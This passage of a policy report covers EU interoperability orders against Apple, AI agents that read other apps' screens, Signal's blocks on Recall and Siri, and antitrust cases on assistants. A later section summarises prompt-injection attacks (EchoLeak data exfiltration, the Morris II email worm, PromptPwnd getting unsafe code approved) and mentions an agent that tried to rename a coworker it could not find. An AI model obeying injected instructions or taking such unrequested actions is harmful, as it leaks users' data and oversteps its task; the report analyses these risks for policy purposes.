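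For automatic Wi-Fi connection, the benchmark is a list of data. By the end of 2025, a non-Apple device had to be able to obtain four things from the iPhone:

1. the network's name;
2. whether the network broadcasts that name;
3. its password, if it has one;
4. its security settings.

By June 2026, Apple had to add any other network information it shared with its own devices. Someone who buys another company's smart glasses can then have them join the office network without retyping the password.

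This feature also shows why such orders worry security engineers. A list of saved networks can reveal where a person lives, works and sees a doctor, and the passwords belong partly to the people who run those networks. The decision makes access subject to the same user controls and permissions that Apple applies to its own devices. This protects users, but only as well as Apple's existing prompts do, and it does not involve the owner of an office network.

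### The new request process

The second decision let Apple keep its request system for existing features, on certain conditions. According to Competition Wave (2025), Apple should build in interoperability from the start for features released afterwards.

Developers can now ask Apple for a technical reference describing a feature that only Apple's own products use, which helps them decide what to request. Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and 40 to share a project plan. It must finish development in 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity, and release the result within 24 months in total.

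A developer whose request fails can appeal to a review board inside Apple and then take the dispute to an independent conciliator. The conciliator's recommendation binds the two sides only if both agree to it. Apple pays the conciliation costs of small and medium-sized companies. Apple must also keep developers' confidential information from the teams that make its own products, so that a start-up does not have to reveal its plans to a competitor.

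These rules clearly improve on a process in which Apple could reject a request largely on its own terms, but they are still slow for AI. An assistant developer that asked for a complex feature in January 2026 might not receive it until January 2028, and by then users could have settled on another product.

### What counts as integrity

Apple argued that opening iOS would put its users' security and privacy at risk. The Commission answered that the exception in Article 6(7) does not cover security or privacy as such. In passages of the device decision quoted by Wolters Kluwer, it reasoned that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications and rejected them in favour of "integrity only". The broader wording of Article 7 supports this reading.

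The Commission also limited Apple's power to choose who benefits from interoperability. Apple may not refuse a company merely because it is not Apple and so "cannot be trusted", since the Commission considers trust a subjective judgement that no outsider can verify. Nor may Apple exclude particular kinds of app or use, because examining each applicant would bring back the case-by-case inquiry into effects that lawmakers had ruled out. *Apple’s EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem ‘integrity’* (Crofts, 2025) also interprets the decision as taking a narrow view of when risk warrants an exemption.

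The Commission had good reason to be wary of a test based on trust, because a gatekeeper could use it to reject any serious competitor. Apple can still impose conditions that are strictly necessary to protect the system and that others can check, such as requiring encrypted connections.

The narrow reading, though, creates a problem for agents that hardly arose with headphones. Engineers usually distinguish a system's integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly altered it, from its confidentiality, meaning that nobody has improperly read its contents. An agent that secretly copies every message on the screen may leave the operating system unaltered. If the Commission or a court used "integrity" in the engineers' sense, the exception would cover an agent that a malicious email could cause to tamper with the phone, but perhaps not one that only read more than it should.

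Under Article 8, the gatekeeper must still comply with data protection and cybersecurity laws, which also bind any rival that handles the data it receives. Those laws mainly regulate the recipient, whereas Apple wants to decide whether the recipient gets the data. In the 2026 Android order, the Commission moved partway toward Apple's position by allowing certification for five features, which Wolters Kluwer sees as contradicting the Apple decision. An agent that operates a phone poses different risks from a device that pairs with one, so a stricter rule for the agent is defensible, but the text of the exception is the same for both.

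### Apple's objections and its lawsuits

Apple warned in December 2024 that other companies might move users' information to their own servers, where they could "combine, profile, and monetize" it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns of Privacy Risks in EU's DMA Interoperability Requirements* (2024). The danger is real because once a watch maker has copied a notification to its servers, no iPhone setting can retrieve it.

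Apple also complained about the effect on its own work. After the decisions, a spokesperson said they would "wrap us in red tape" (Jackson, 2025, *EU Cracks Down on Apple for Anti-Competitive Behavior*). At a public workshop on its compliance, Apple's lawyers said the company used to abandon features that performed badly in testing or fell short of its privacy standards, but the decisions now obliged it to ship certain solutions regardless (Wolters Kluwer, *Apple’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*). That complaint has some merit for the nine features, because Apple cannot change their deadlines by itself.

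Apple has also held products back in Europe. In June 2024 it said that because of the Act it would not offer Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, or iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, in the EU that year. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Apple launched live translation through AirPods in September 2025 but did not offer it in the EU until the end of the year. The Commission replies that Article 6(7) does not prohibit any launch and that the gatekeeper decides whether to launch. This is legally correct, but a company that must prepare a feature for competitors as well as itself has more work to do before it can launch, and a reason to make the rule look burdensome.

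Apple first challenged Article 6(7) in November 2023, when it contested its designation as a gatekeeper. It argued that the duty was disproportionate and violated its right to property. The General Court dismissed the case on 8 July 2026 without ruling on that argument. The *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) explains that the designation rested on Article 3, so Apple could not use that case to contest a duty that applied only after designation. Apple objected that it would then have to break the rule before it could challenge it. The court replied that a gatekeeper can contest Article 6(7) by challenging a specification decision, which does not involve a finding of breach.

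By then, Apple had already brought such actions against both March 2025 decisions. MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) reports Apple's claim that the Commission "exceeded the limits on its competence" and made errors over Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing. Apple also repeats its fundamental-rights argument. Both cases were still pending in July 2026, according to FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026). FSFE, a free-software charity, intervened against Apple in the first case and has permission to intervene in the second. Whether the narrow reading of integrity survives depends on the court's ruling, which will also bind Google.

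### What has reached developers and users

The decisions are binding while the litigation continues, and Apple has been carrying them out in stages. iOS 26, released in September 2025, gave developers an interface for Wi-Fi Aware. From 15 December 2025 they could test proximity pairing and improved notifications in a beta version of iOS 26.3.

Developers who rely on the request process report less progress. FSFE says they still face uncertainty, delays and refusals when they request access to features Apple controls. FSFE campaigns for open access and collects such complaints, so its evidence may not be typical. Small developers, however, are the least able to wait two years for an answer. The contrast suggests that the Commission gets better results when it specifies a feature, a standard and a date than when it regulates how Apple handles requests.

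### A minimum for rivals, but no limit on the gatekeeper

Article 6(7) entitles rivals to the same access as the gatekeeper's own service, but it does not limit how much access that service may have. Suppose a phone maker's agent reads only the calendar, and rivals receive the same access. If the maker lets its agent read the screen of every app a year later, rivals become entitled to do so too. App developers such as Signal or a bank have no say at either point.

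The maker of an operating system could withdraw the access from everyone, including itself, as Microsoft could have done with the Windows kernel. Under the process decision, however, Apple must give notice before it retires an interoperability solution and support it for at least three more major releases of iOS or iPadOS, or about three years at Apple's usual pace. The rule protects developers from losing access suddenly, but it could also delay Apple in withdrawing access that proved dangerous, unless Apple justified a faster withdrawal under the integrity exception.

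Articles 5(2) and 6(2) of the Act restrict what a gatekeeper does with data after obtaining it, but neither lets an app's developer stop the gatekeeper from reading the app. Article 5(2) requires the gatekeeper to get consent before combining personal data across services or using data from third-party apps for advertising. Article 6(2) bars it from using business users' non-public data to compete with them, so Google could not study the orders placed through a delivery app on Android to launch its own delivery service.

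Article 6(7) itself might offer Signal some help, because a messenger is also a provider of services. If Apple or Google gave its own messaging or payment app a way to hide from agents, Signal could ask for the same feature free of charge. Nobody has tested this argument, and it fails if the gatekeeper leaves its own apps exposed to agents too.

The Commission can update the duties without new legislation, but mainly to extend them to more services or beneficiaries or to specify how gatekeepers must perform them. A rule limiting what a gatekeeper's own agent may read in other companies' apps would probably exceed that power and need a vote by the European Parliament and the member states.

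## What system-level agents did to app security, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, Microsoft, Google and Apple each released AI features that read other companies' apps. The earliest was Recall, which Microsoft announced on 20 May 2024. The DMA gave developers no right to refuse these features, so those who objected improvised with settings meant for other purposes.

### Recall as Microsoft first built it

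Microsoft designed Recall for Copilot+ PCs, Windows machines with an extra chip for running AI models. Every few seconds, Recall took a screenshot, extracted the text and saved the result for the user to search. Someone who vaguely remembered a friend's message about a Korean restaurant could ask for the restaurant's name and get back a screenshot of the chat.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, described what he found when he ran an early copy. Recall wrote the text into an ordinary database file in the user's folder, and any program running while the user was logged in could read it. His other findings included:

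- The file held almost all the text the user had seen, sorted by app. Recall skipped private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Google's Chrome.
- Messages that the user deleted from Signal or WhatsApp stayed in the file, as did messages that an app had deleted automatically.
- Several days of use took up only about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of activity in seconds.
- A second account on the same PC could open the first user's file.

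Beaumont then tried a common type of password-stealing malware on his own machine. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the malware had copied the Recall data. In *1st June 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the data stayed on the device but malware could now target a single file full of valuable information.

Recall also undermined disappearing messages. If Alice set a Signal message to vanish after a day, Signal deleted it from Bob's app on time, but Recall kept the text on his PC indefinitely. Neither Alice nor Signal could know this, and Bob might not have known either, because Beaumont found that Recall was on unless the user switched it off during set-up.

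### The redesign and what it left out

Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024. In Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, it promised to decrypt the screenshots only after the user had proved their identity. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) followed in September with a much fuller redesign:

- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and the user can remove it from Windows.
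- It encrypts every screenshot and does the sensitive processing in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the Windows kernel cannot read.
- To search, the user must pass a face or fingerprint check, and the authorisation expires after a time.
- A filter tries to leave out passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers. Users can also exclude particular apps and websites, or delete what Recall has saved.
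- The screenshots stay on the PC, and Microsoft does not receive them.

These changes dealt with most of what Beaumont had found, but they gave all the new choices to the PC's owner. Microsoft's first design principle was that the user "is always in control". Developers could give Recall links back to the right place in their apps, but the developer of a messaging app still had no dedicated way to keep the app's content out of Recall.

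Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025. A year later the company was in dispute with Alexander Hagenah, a researcher who had also exposed weaknesses in the first version. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Hagenah considered the encryption and the enclave sound. The weak point was the program that displays the screenshots, which receives them after decryption and has much less protection. Once the user had logged in to Recall, other software running under the same account could obtain everything without administrator rights. Hagenah reported this on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented design.

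The commentary *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sided with Microsoft, arguing that Recall protects data just as the company had always claimed. That is defensible by the usual standards of Windows, where programs can generally reach the files of the user who runs them. But Microsoft had also written in 2024 that the design restricted malware trying to "ride along" with a user's login, which is roughly what Hagenah's tool did. Recall also makes an ordinary malware infection more harmful, because the malware may get messages that Signal has deleted as well as those still stored on the PC.

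### How Signal and Brave kept Recall out

On 21 May 2025, Signal released its block on Recall, which uses the copy-protection flag for films. According to Microsoft's documentation, which jlund quoted, the flag would keep a window out of Recall. Signal turned the block on by default on Windows 11, and users can switch it off only after a warning.

With the block on, people cannot share their Signal window in a video call. The block also harms screen readers. Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy, says this is because programs such as NVDA rely on the same access as Recall's text recognition.

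The web browser Brave found a better way to block Microsoft Recall. Microsoft had promised not to record private browsing windows, so Brave now tells Windows that every tab is private, according to Sahib's *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*. Recall skips the tabs, while ordinary screenshots and screen readers keep working. Sahib says Brave made the change partly to protect people whose violent partners have access to their computers. AdGuard, which makes an ad blocker, also began blocking Recall and called background screen captures "unsettling", as quoted in Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*.

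Signal could not use Brave's method because, according to Microsoft's developer documentation, the private-window setting works only for programs registered to open web addresses. Microsoft therefore had a way to hide a single window from Recall without breaking anything else, but chose to offer it only to browsers.

That choice may give Signal a claim under Article 6(7) of the DMA, because Microsoft's own browser uses the exclusion for its private windows. Microsoft would probably answer that it treats all browsers alike and that Signal is not a browser.

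### Whittaker and Tiwari's argument

Recall was Signal's first example of a wider problem. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) records an interview at a United Nations conference in Geneva in which Whittaker made the general argument. She and Tiwari developed it in December 2025 in a talk at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. CCC's *AI Agent, AI Spy* (2025) gives the abstract, and Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup* has a transcript.

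They argue that an agent becomes more useful as it learns more about its user, so its maker always has a reason to widen its access. It also has to act without asking permission at every step, because arranging a weekend trip from Paris to Berlin might take hundreds of separate operations involving the user's bank, airline and calendar. The agent therefore needs lasting access to many apps at once. If the operating system provides that access, an app cannot block it, and whether the app's promises hold then depends on how the agent behaves. Whittaker compares the old separation between apps and the system to the barrier that keeps germs in the blood from reaching the brain.

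The third step is the most open to dispute. In Geneva, Whittaker likened an agent's access to "root", the power to do anything on a machine, but added that she was speaking loosely and that not all agents have it. The argument applies fully to features that read whatever is on the screen, but much less to structured integration or to Gemini's screen automation, which Google limits to a few apps.

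The talk also argued that agents are too unreliable to be trusted this much. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 30-step task only about 21% of the time. Whittaker cited a Carnegie Mellon University test in a simulated office, where the best models failed 70% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the employee it was supposed to message, so it tried to rename another employee. This argument is weaker now because models have improved a great deal. At 99.5% per step, an agent completes the same 30-step task 86% of the time. But people will give more access to an agent that works, so better reliability makes the privacy problem larger.

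### What Signal wants changed

Whittaker and Tiwari called their proposals first aid rather than a cure. Besides asking companies to stop deploying such features recklessly, they made four demands:

- **Closed by default.** Agents should inspect only those apps whose developers have declared, in a file that comes with the app, that they accept it.
- **Control for each app.** Users should be able to grant or refuse an agent access to one app at a time.
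- **Transparency.** Companies should document what their agents read and where the data goes. Users should have a live log in plain language, with entries such as "agent captured screen".
- **Protection for researchers** who look for weaknesses in these systems.

The first demand is stronger in the talk than in the abstract. In the abstract, agents would have to stay out of apps that developers mark as sensitive, whereas in the talk they would have to stay out of every app until its developer lets them in. The talk's version would protect a small hospital whose developer has never heard of Recall. Whittaker said that even Signal's engineers might have missed Recall for a while if they had not already been worried about agents, because it arrived within a large Windows update.

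The stronger version could also harm competition more. Whittaker herself said in Geneva that Spotify would not want an agent's maker to get its data on what people listen to, which is a commercial interest unrelated to private messages. If every developer had to opt in, a large company could open its apps to its own agent and leave rival agents out. The maker of a new assistant would have to persuade thousands of developers one by one, while Google could start with Gmail, Maps and Calendar. A rule limited to sensitive apps would avoid much of this, but someone would have to decide which apps qualify.

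### Siri AI, Gemini and Signal's block of November 2026

In September 2026 Apple released iOS 27 with Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that can answer questions about what is on the screen. At first neither users nor developers could keep this feature out of a particular app. Apple then added a setting called Excluded Apps in iOS 27.2, dated 26 October in Apple's release notes, according to the anoni.net community's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). Siri AI was not available on iPhones in the European Union at the time, so the setting had no effect there.

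Thorin Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the change for EFF, which had campaigned for it. The fuller Chinese version of the anoni.net article, *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), summarises his comparison with Android. If a user excludes Signal on an iPhone, Siri can no longer identify anything on Signal's screen. On Android, Signal never agreed to work with Gemini, so Gemini has no direct connection to it. However, Gemini can still reach Signal's messages in two other ways:

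- A setting called Device Assistance lets Gemini read notifications, which may contain the text of a message. Gemini also needs this setting for basic jobs such as starting a timer, so EFF suspects that most people have it on.
- Gemini can read the screen when the user asks for help with it. Users can turn this off altogether, but not for Signal alone.

Signal announced its own block on screen capture on 20 November 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, says that the app now prevents screenshots on iOS 27 and, on Android versions where it can detect an AI assistant trying to capture the screen, blocks the attempt. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, describes a default ban on screenshots on both systems, which is broader than Whittaker's account of Android. Users can switch the protection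 off.

Whittaker lists several gaps in the block. It does not stop agents from reaching messages through stored files, and Signal could not offer it on Macs without badly damaging the app. Whittaker describes what these features could expose, not a known leak of Signal messages, and Siri reading the screen when a user asks a question exposes far less than a screenshot every few seconds. The risk is still hard to assess, because Apple and Google had documented so little that Signal's engineers spent months working out how the two assistants get their data.

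In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) calls the block a useful new barrier and stresses that it is on by default. That is its main advantage over Apple's setting, which helps only people who look for it.

### Whose consent counts

Microsoft answered critics of Recall by saying that the user chooses. Apple's Excluded Apps setting and much of EFF's campaign follow the same principle. The case for it is strong, because the phone belongs to the user, who could always pass a message on anyway. Someone with poor eyesight may want an assistant to read their chats, and a messaging app that forbids this overrides its own user's wishes.

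But one user's opt-in also exposes everyone who writes to that user, as CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* also notes, and the exposure grows with the size of the group. If ten people share a chat and each has a 30% chance of having an agent that reads the screen, the chance that no agent reads the chat is 0.7^10, or about 3%. So even someone who has turned off every AI feature can't assume the chat is private.

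A block that is on by default reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. If only 5% of people switch it off and let an agent in, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 40%, rather than 97%.

Whittaker doubts that people can meaningfully consent to a system whose actions they can't predict. She compares it to letting in plumbers who keep a copy of the keys and may knock down the walls. Her doubt seems justified for an agent with open-ended access, but less so for a request such as "read me this message".

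The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Signal already accepts that users make the final decision, since it lets them disable its protection on every system where it offers it. They disagree about what should happen to people who never make a choice, and about whether the operating system should give developers a precise tool for protecting them. Whittaker wrote in November 2026 that Google and Apple were discussing this with Signal and that she was cautiously optimistic. She rejected in advance the option of processing the data in a sealed environment that even its operator can't inspect. This could reduce leaks, but the company that runs the operating system would still decide how much privacy an app can promise.

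### What hidden instructions have made agents do

Consent also fails to protect users from indirect prompt injection, because the instructions come from an outsider. Tiwari explained in the December talk that language models cannot reliably tell the text they are supposed to work on from the commands they are supposed to obey. He said that the large AI companies admit they have no complete fix. The talk described attacks with these outcomes:

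| Case | What the attack could achieve | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, against Microsoft's Copilot assistant | Send sensitive data to an outsider's server | Ask for a summary of unread email, without opening the harmful one |
| Morris II, a worm named after an early internet worm | Spread from one email account to the next and take data from each | Use an AI assistant that processes email |
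| PromptPwnd, against AI tools that review code | Get unsafe code approved | Leave the review to the tool |

EchoLeak is the most relevant case for the agents in this dispute because it combined private data, a message from a stranger and a way to send information out. A phone assistant that reads messages and acts in apps also combines all three. Not opening suspicious emails would not have protected the recipient.

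Tiwari also cited research on servers that connect agents to outside data and tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Up to 5% of the publicly available servers studied had known, unfixed weaknesses. An agent that uses many of these servers is exposed to the weaknesses of the least secure one.

These cases show that the attacks are possible, but they give no success rate for an ordinary phone. The study of 13 models that Apple cited to the Commission does not give one either, since an attack on a susceptible model might work one time in two or one in a thousand. Even if an attack works only once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who gets one harmful email to the assistants of a million users would succeed about a thousand times. A confirmation step before payments would prevent some of the damage, but it would not stop an agent from passing on what it had already read.

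### What an app can do today

An app's developer has a handful of controls, most of which close one channel and leave others open.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Does it bind the system's own agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-protection flag on Windows | All screenshots of the app, including Recall's | Files and notifications; it can also break screen readers | Yes |
| Private-window setting on Windows | Recall's screenshots only | Every app that is not a browser | Yes |
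| Signal's screenshot block on iOS 27 | Siri AI's reading of the screen | Files and notifications | Yes, for the screen |
| Signal's block on Android | Screen capture by an assistant that Signal can detect | Notifications, and assistants it cannot detect | Yes, where detection works |
| Declaring no actions for agents on Android | Direct calls to the app's functions | Screen reading and screen automation | Yes, for direct calls |
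| Marking content as sensitive on Android | Reading through the accessibility interface, except by declared tools for disabled people | Agents that get the screen another way | Only if the agent uses that interface |

All of these work only as long as the operating system continues to apply them. Tiwari calls the Windows flag a bandage on a bullet wound because an update could change how it works at any time. A developer cannot test for such a change in advance, and a court or regulator would have trouble noticing it, just as the Commission had trouble noticing that Microsoft's browser menu had disappeared.

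Declared actions, which seem to be the best of these controls, do little to restrict an agent that can also use screen automation. A bank could offer "show balance" and leave out "send money", but the agent could still open the bank's app and tap the send button.

Microsoft has been testing another approach on Windows since late 2025. It gives an agent its own account and a workspace, a separate desktop where the agent can run programs while the user does something else. Windows can then limit which folders the agent may open and record its actions under its own name. This would contain the damage if a malicious email took over the agent. It protects Signal less, because the agent can still read any chat the user lets it open in the workspace, and the separation doesn't stop Recall from recording the user's own desktop.

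### One trusted agent or many

Some of these risks remain just as large when rivals are kept out. Even a single agent from a company that everyone trusts can expose a correspondent who never agreed to its use, preserve a message that should have disappeared, or obey a hidden instruction in an email.

Other risks grow with the number of agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, and the leaks are independent, a user with six agents faces a risk of almost 6%. If all six run on the same AI model, a single harmful email might fool them all at once. The chance of an incident would then be closer to 1%, but an incident would involve more companies' systems. Morris II suggests that assistants that read each other's messages can also pass an attack along.

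Refusing to open a phone's official channels doesn't necessarily limit the number of agents, though. Whittaker warns that third-party agents such as Meta's Muse ask users for deep permissions during set-up, and that many rely on accessibility settings meant for disabled people. Signal's new block mainly targets Apple's and Google's assistants, and Whittaker says developers still need tools against the others. A rival agent that could call a few declared actions through an official channel would have less reason to ask for access to the whole screen.

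## Antitrust cases on AI assistants since 2024, and a tying claim worked through

Signal's screen blocks do not help developers of rival assistants, who in most countries can rely only on ordinary antitrust law. Courts and authorities have dealt with AI assistants in several antitrust cases since 2024, but none has decided whether an operating system maker may reserve access to other apps for its own agent.

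### What the Google search remedy does about Gemini

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. As Scott Morton recounts, Google paid Apple about 36% of search revenue to be the default search engine in Safari, Siri and Spotlight (the iPhone's built-in search). It also required Android phone makers to install Google Search and put it on the home screen. Rivals therefore received too few queries to improve their results.

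When Mehta held the remedy hearing in spring 2025, many people were already asking chatbots questions they used to type into Google. The Justice Department sought penalties that CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today* called sweeping, including a forced sale of Chrome. A Perplexity executive testified that a contract with Google prevented Motorola from making Perplexity's AI assistant the default on its phones.

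Mehta announced his remedy in September 2025 and settled the details that December. It lasts six years. He had not found a monopoly in AI, but he included Gemini so that Google could not repeat its search strategy there. The main terms on assistants are:

- Google may not make a licence for the Play Store, or for any other Google app, conditional on a phone maker installing Gemini.
- Google may not make payments for placing one app, such as Search, depend on placing another, such as Gemini.
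- Google may not stop a partner from offering a rival AI product alongside its own.
- A deal that makes Google's search engine or AI app the default may last no more than a year.

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, partly because Google had not used its ownership of the browser to impose the illegal restraints. He also let Google keep paying for placement, because a ban would have hurt companies that depend on the money, such as Apple and Mozilla, and because AI companies already had the funds and technology to challenge Google. American enforcers have now failed three times to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

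These terms regulate Google's contracts, not Android's code. Samsung could install ChatGPT next to Gemini and take money for both, but the terms on Gemini don't require Google to let ChatGPT read AppSearch or call other apps' functions. The remedy helps most where a phone maker is willing and able to give a preinstalled rival special permissions of its own, and does little for an assistant that people download.

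Both sides have appealed. Enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the monopoly finding overturned and argues that it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The two sides jointly asked the court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

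### The Justice Department's case against Apple

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in New Jersey in March 2024, alleging that it protects the iPhone by restricting products that would make it easier to switch phones. Their examples include "super apps" that combine many services, cloud gaming, and rival watches and digital wallets. AI agents are not central to the complaint, but the theory would fit them well because a good agent, like a super app, makes it matter less which phone someone uses.

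The complaint also disputes Apple's likely defence of privacy and security, calling it an "elastic shield" that Apple stretches to suit its business. It points out that Apple left text messages between iPhones and Android phones unencrypted. A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, and the trial had not started as of September 2026, according to Law360.

### Gemini inside Siri

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would use Gemini as the basis for its next foundation models, the large models behind Siri and other features. According to press reports that Scott Morton cites, Google is supplying a custom version with about a trillion parameters, which Apple can use to train smaller models that run on its devices. Apple will reportedly pay about $1 billion a year, and up to $5 billion in total.

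Scott Morton doubts that the reported $1 billion price Apple pays Google for AI means much. Google already pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for search traffic. If Google raised that by $2 billion, it would in effect be paying Apple $1 billion to use its AI, although the AI contract would look the same.

She wants the European Commission to investigate the deal separately, because the Android order cannot cover it. If Google favours Gemini on Android and a contract also keeps rivals off the iPhone, rivals lose both of the main ways to reach phone users. She accepts that the investigation may prove unnecessary if Apple opens iOS far enough under the DMA.

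An investigation seems justified, but the comparison with search is imperfect. Google's search deal brought it billions of queries that it could learn from. Apple says it will keep personal data from Google under the AI deal, so Google may learn much less. Apple also still works with OpenAI. An authority would need to check whether the contract restricts Apple's use of other models, what data Google receives, and whether the search payments changed when the AI deal was made. The American remedy may not cover the AI deal, because its terms concern the distribution of products such as the Gemini app, and Siri is Apple's product.

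### xAI's suit over ChatGPT in Siri

Apple's earlier partnership, with OpenAI, let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and its sister company X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas. They claimed that Apple had integrated ChatGPT exclusively and had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots (Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026)). Apple and OpenAI replied that the arrangement had never been exclusive (Constantin's *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (2026)). Apple's later deal with Google gives that reply some support.

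Elon Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 but kept those against OpenAI. The settlement with Apple is confidential, and the court refused to let OpenAI see it, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports. Because the claims against Apple were settled, other developers have no ruling on them to rely on. If Apple gave xAI better access in return, those developers cannot find out the terms.

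### Copilot and the bundling of Microsoft's products

No court has yet ruled on whether Microsoft may bundle its Copilot assistant with Windows. The US Federal Trade Commission opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that covers AI. Australia's competition and consumer authority sued Microsoft in October 2025 over Copilot in Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. It alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, and hid a cheaper "Classic" plan without Copilot.

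The Australian case rests on consumer law, but the Classic plan would also be relevant in an antitrust case, because the D.C. Circuit said that a cheaper unbundled version could count against a bundle.

The nearest European precedent concerns Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and video program. Slack complained in 2020 that Microsoft was bundling Teams with Office. In September 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to sell Office without Teams at a lower price. The lower price avoids the main fault of Windows XP N, which lacked a media player but cost the same as the full version. But the promise came five years after the complaint, when Teams was already well established.

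### WhatsApp as a test of speed

The Commission moved much faster over AI chatbots in WhatsApp. Businesses connect to WhatsApp through an interface that had also let people chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia. On 15 October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants other than its own. According to *Reaching tipping point*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld, the Commission opened a case on 4 December and sent its objections on 9 February 2026. Meta let rivals back in on 4 March for a fee, and in April the Commission objected that the fee amounted to another ban.

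On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. It did so through interim measures, temporary orders that an authority can issue before it finishes an investigation. The legal test, set out in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), requires two things:

1. At first sight, the company has infringed competition law.
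2. There is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

The Commission had used its power to impose interim measures only once since 2004, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Italy's competition authority moved even faster, imposing interim measures on Meta in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026).

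A February 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice made the case easier. It concerned Android Auto, Google's system for car screens, from which Google had excluded an Italian app for charging electric cars. The court held that a dominant company that has built a platform for others to use may break the law by refusing access, even if rivals could survive without it. The company may still refuse if access would compromise the platform's integrity or security. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* concludes that Meta's terms were probably illegal on this basis alone.

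Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that they put too much strain on its systems, and that the fee restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published in October (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta also objects that the order gives OpenAI and other very large companies something for free that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This objection has some force for OpenAI, but less for a start-up like Luzia.

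Meta appealed the EU's interim antitrust order on WhatsApp in August 2026 (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). Courts can suspend interim orders, and Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* reports that in 2001 a court suspended one within months. If this order survives, it lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

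The order came less than eight months after Meta changed its terms, but it required unusually little of Meta. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, stressed in her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta did not have to build anything and only had to go back to what it had been doing. Android has never given rival assistants the access that Gemini has, so an interim order to open the screen or the action channels to them would require new engineering and safeguards. A mistake could also be hard to undo after an agent had copied people's messages.

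WhatsApp's interface also poses little risk to the privacy of users' other conversations, because a connected assistant receives the messages people send to it but not their chats with friends.

### A tying claim and its easiest elements

Suppose a company supplies the operating system on 70% of a country's phones and includes an agent that users can switch off. Only this agent can read the screen and act in other apps. Rival assistants are popular and free to download, but they work only as ordinary apps. The developer of one rival sues under antitrust law.

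An American court would apply the rule of reason and look for harm in the market for the agent, while a European authority would apply the two-part test from the Android case.

Separate demand is easy to prove, because hundreds of millions of people have chosen an assistant that did not come with their phone. The company might answer that its assistant is a function of the operating system, like copy and paste, which nobody buys separately. That argument is unlikely to end the case in either legal system, because integrated products can still count as separate. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), a dispute about the iPhone's app store, the federal appeals court in California accepted that there were two products. But it followed the D.C. Circuit in applying the rule of reason to platform software, and Epic lost its tying claim.

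The company's market power is also fairly easy to prove, because it has 70% of phones. This can be harder in real cases. The Justice Department puts Apple's share of American smartphone revenue above 65%. The iPhone's share is smaller in Europe, so a claimant there would probably have to argue that Apple has power over iPhone owners because they are so reluctant to switch.

### Coercion when the agent can be switched off

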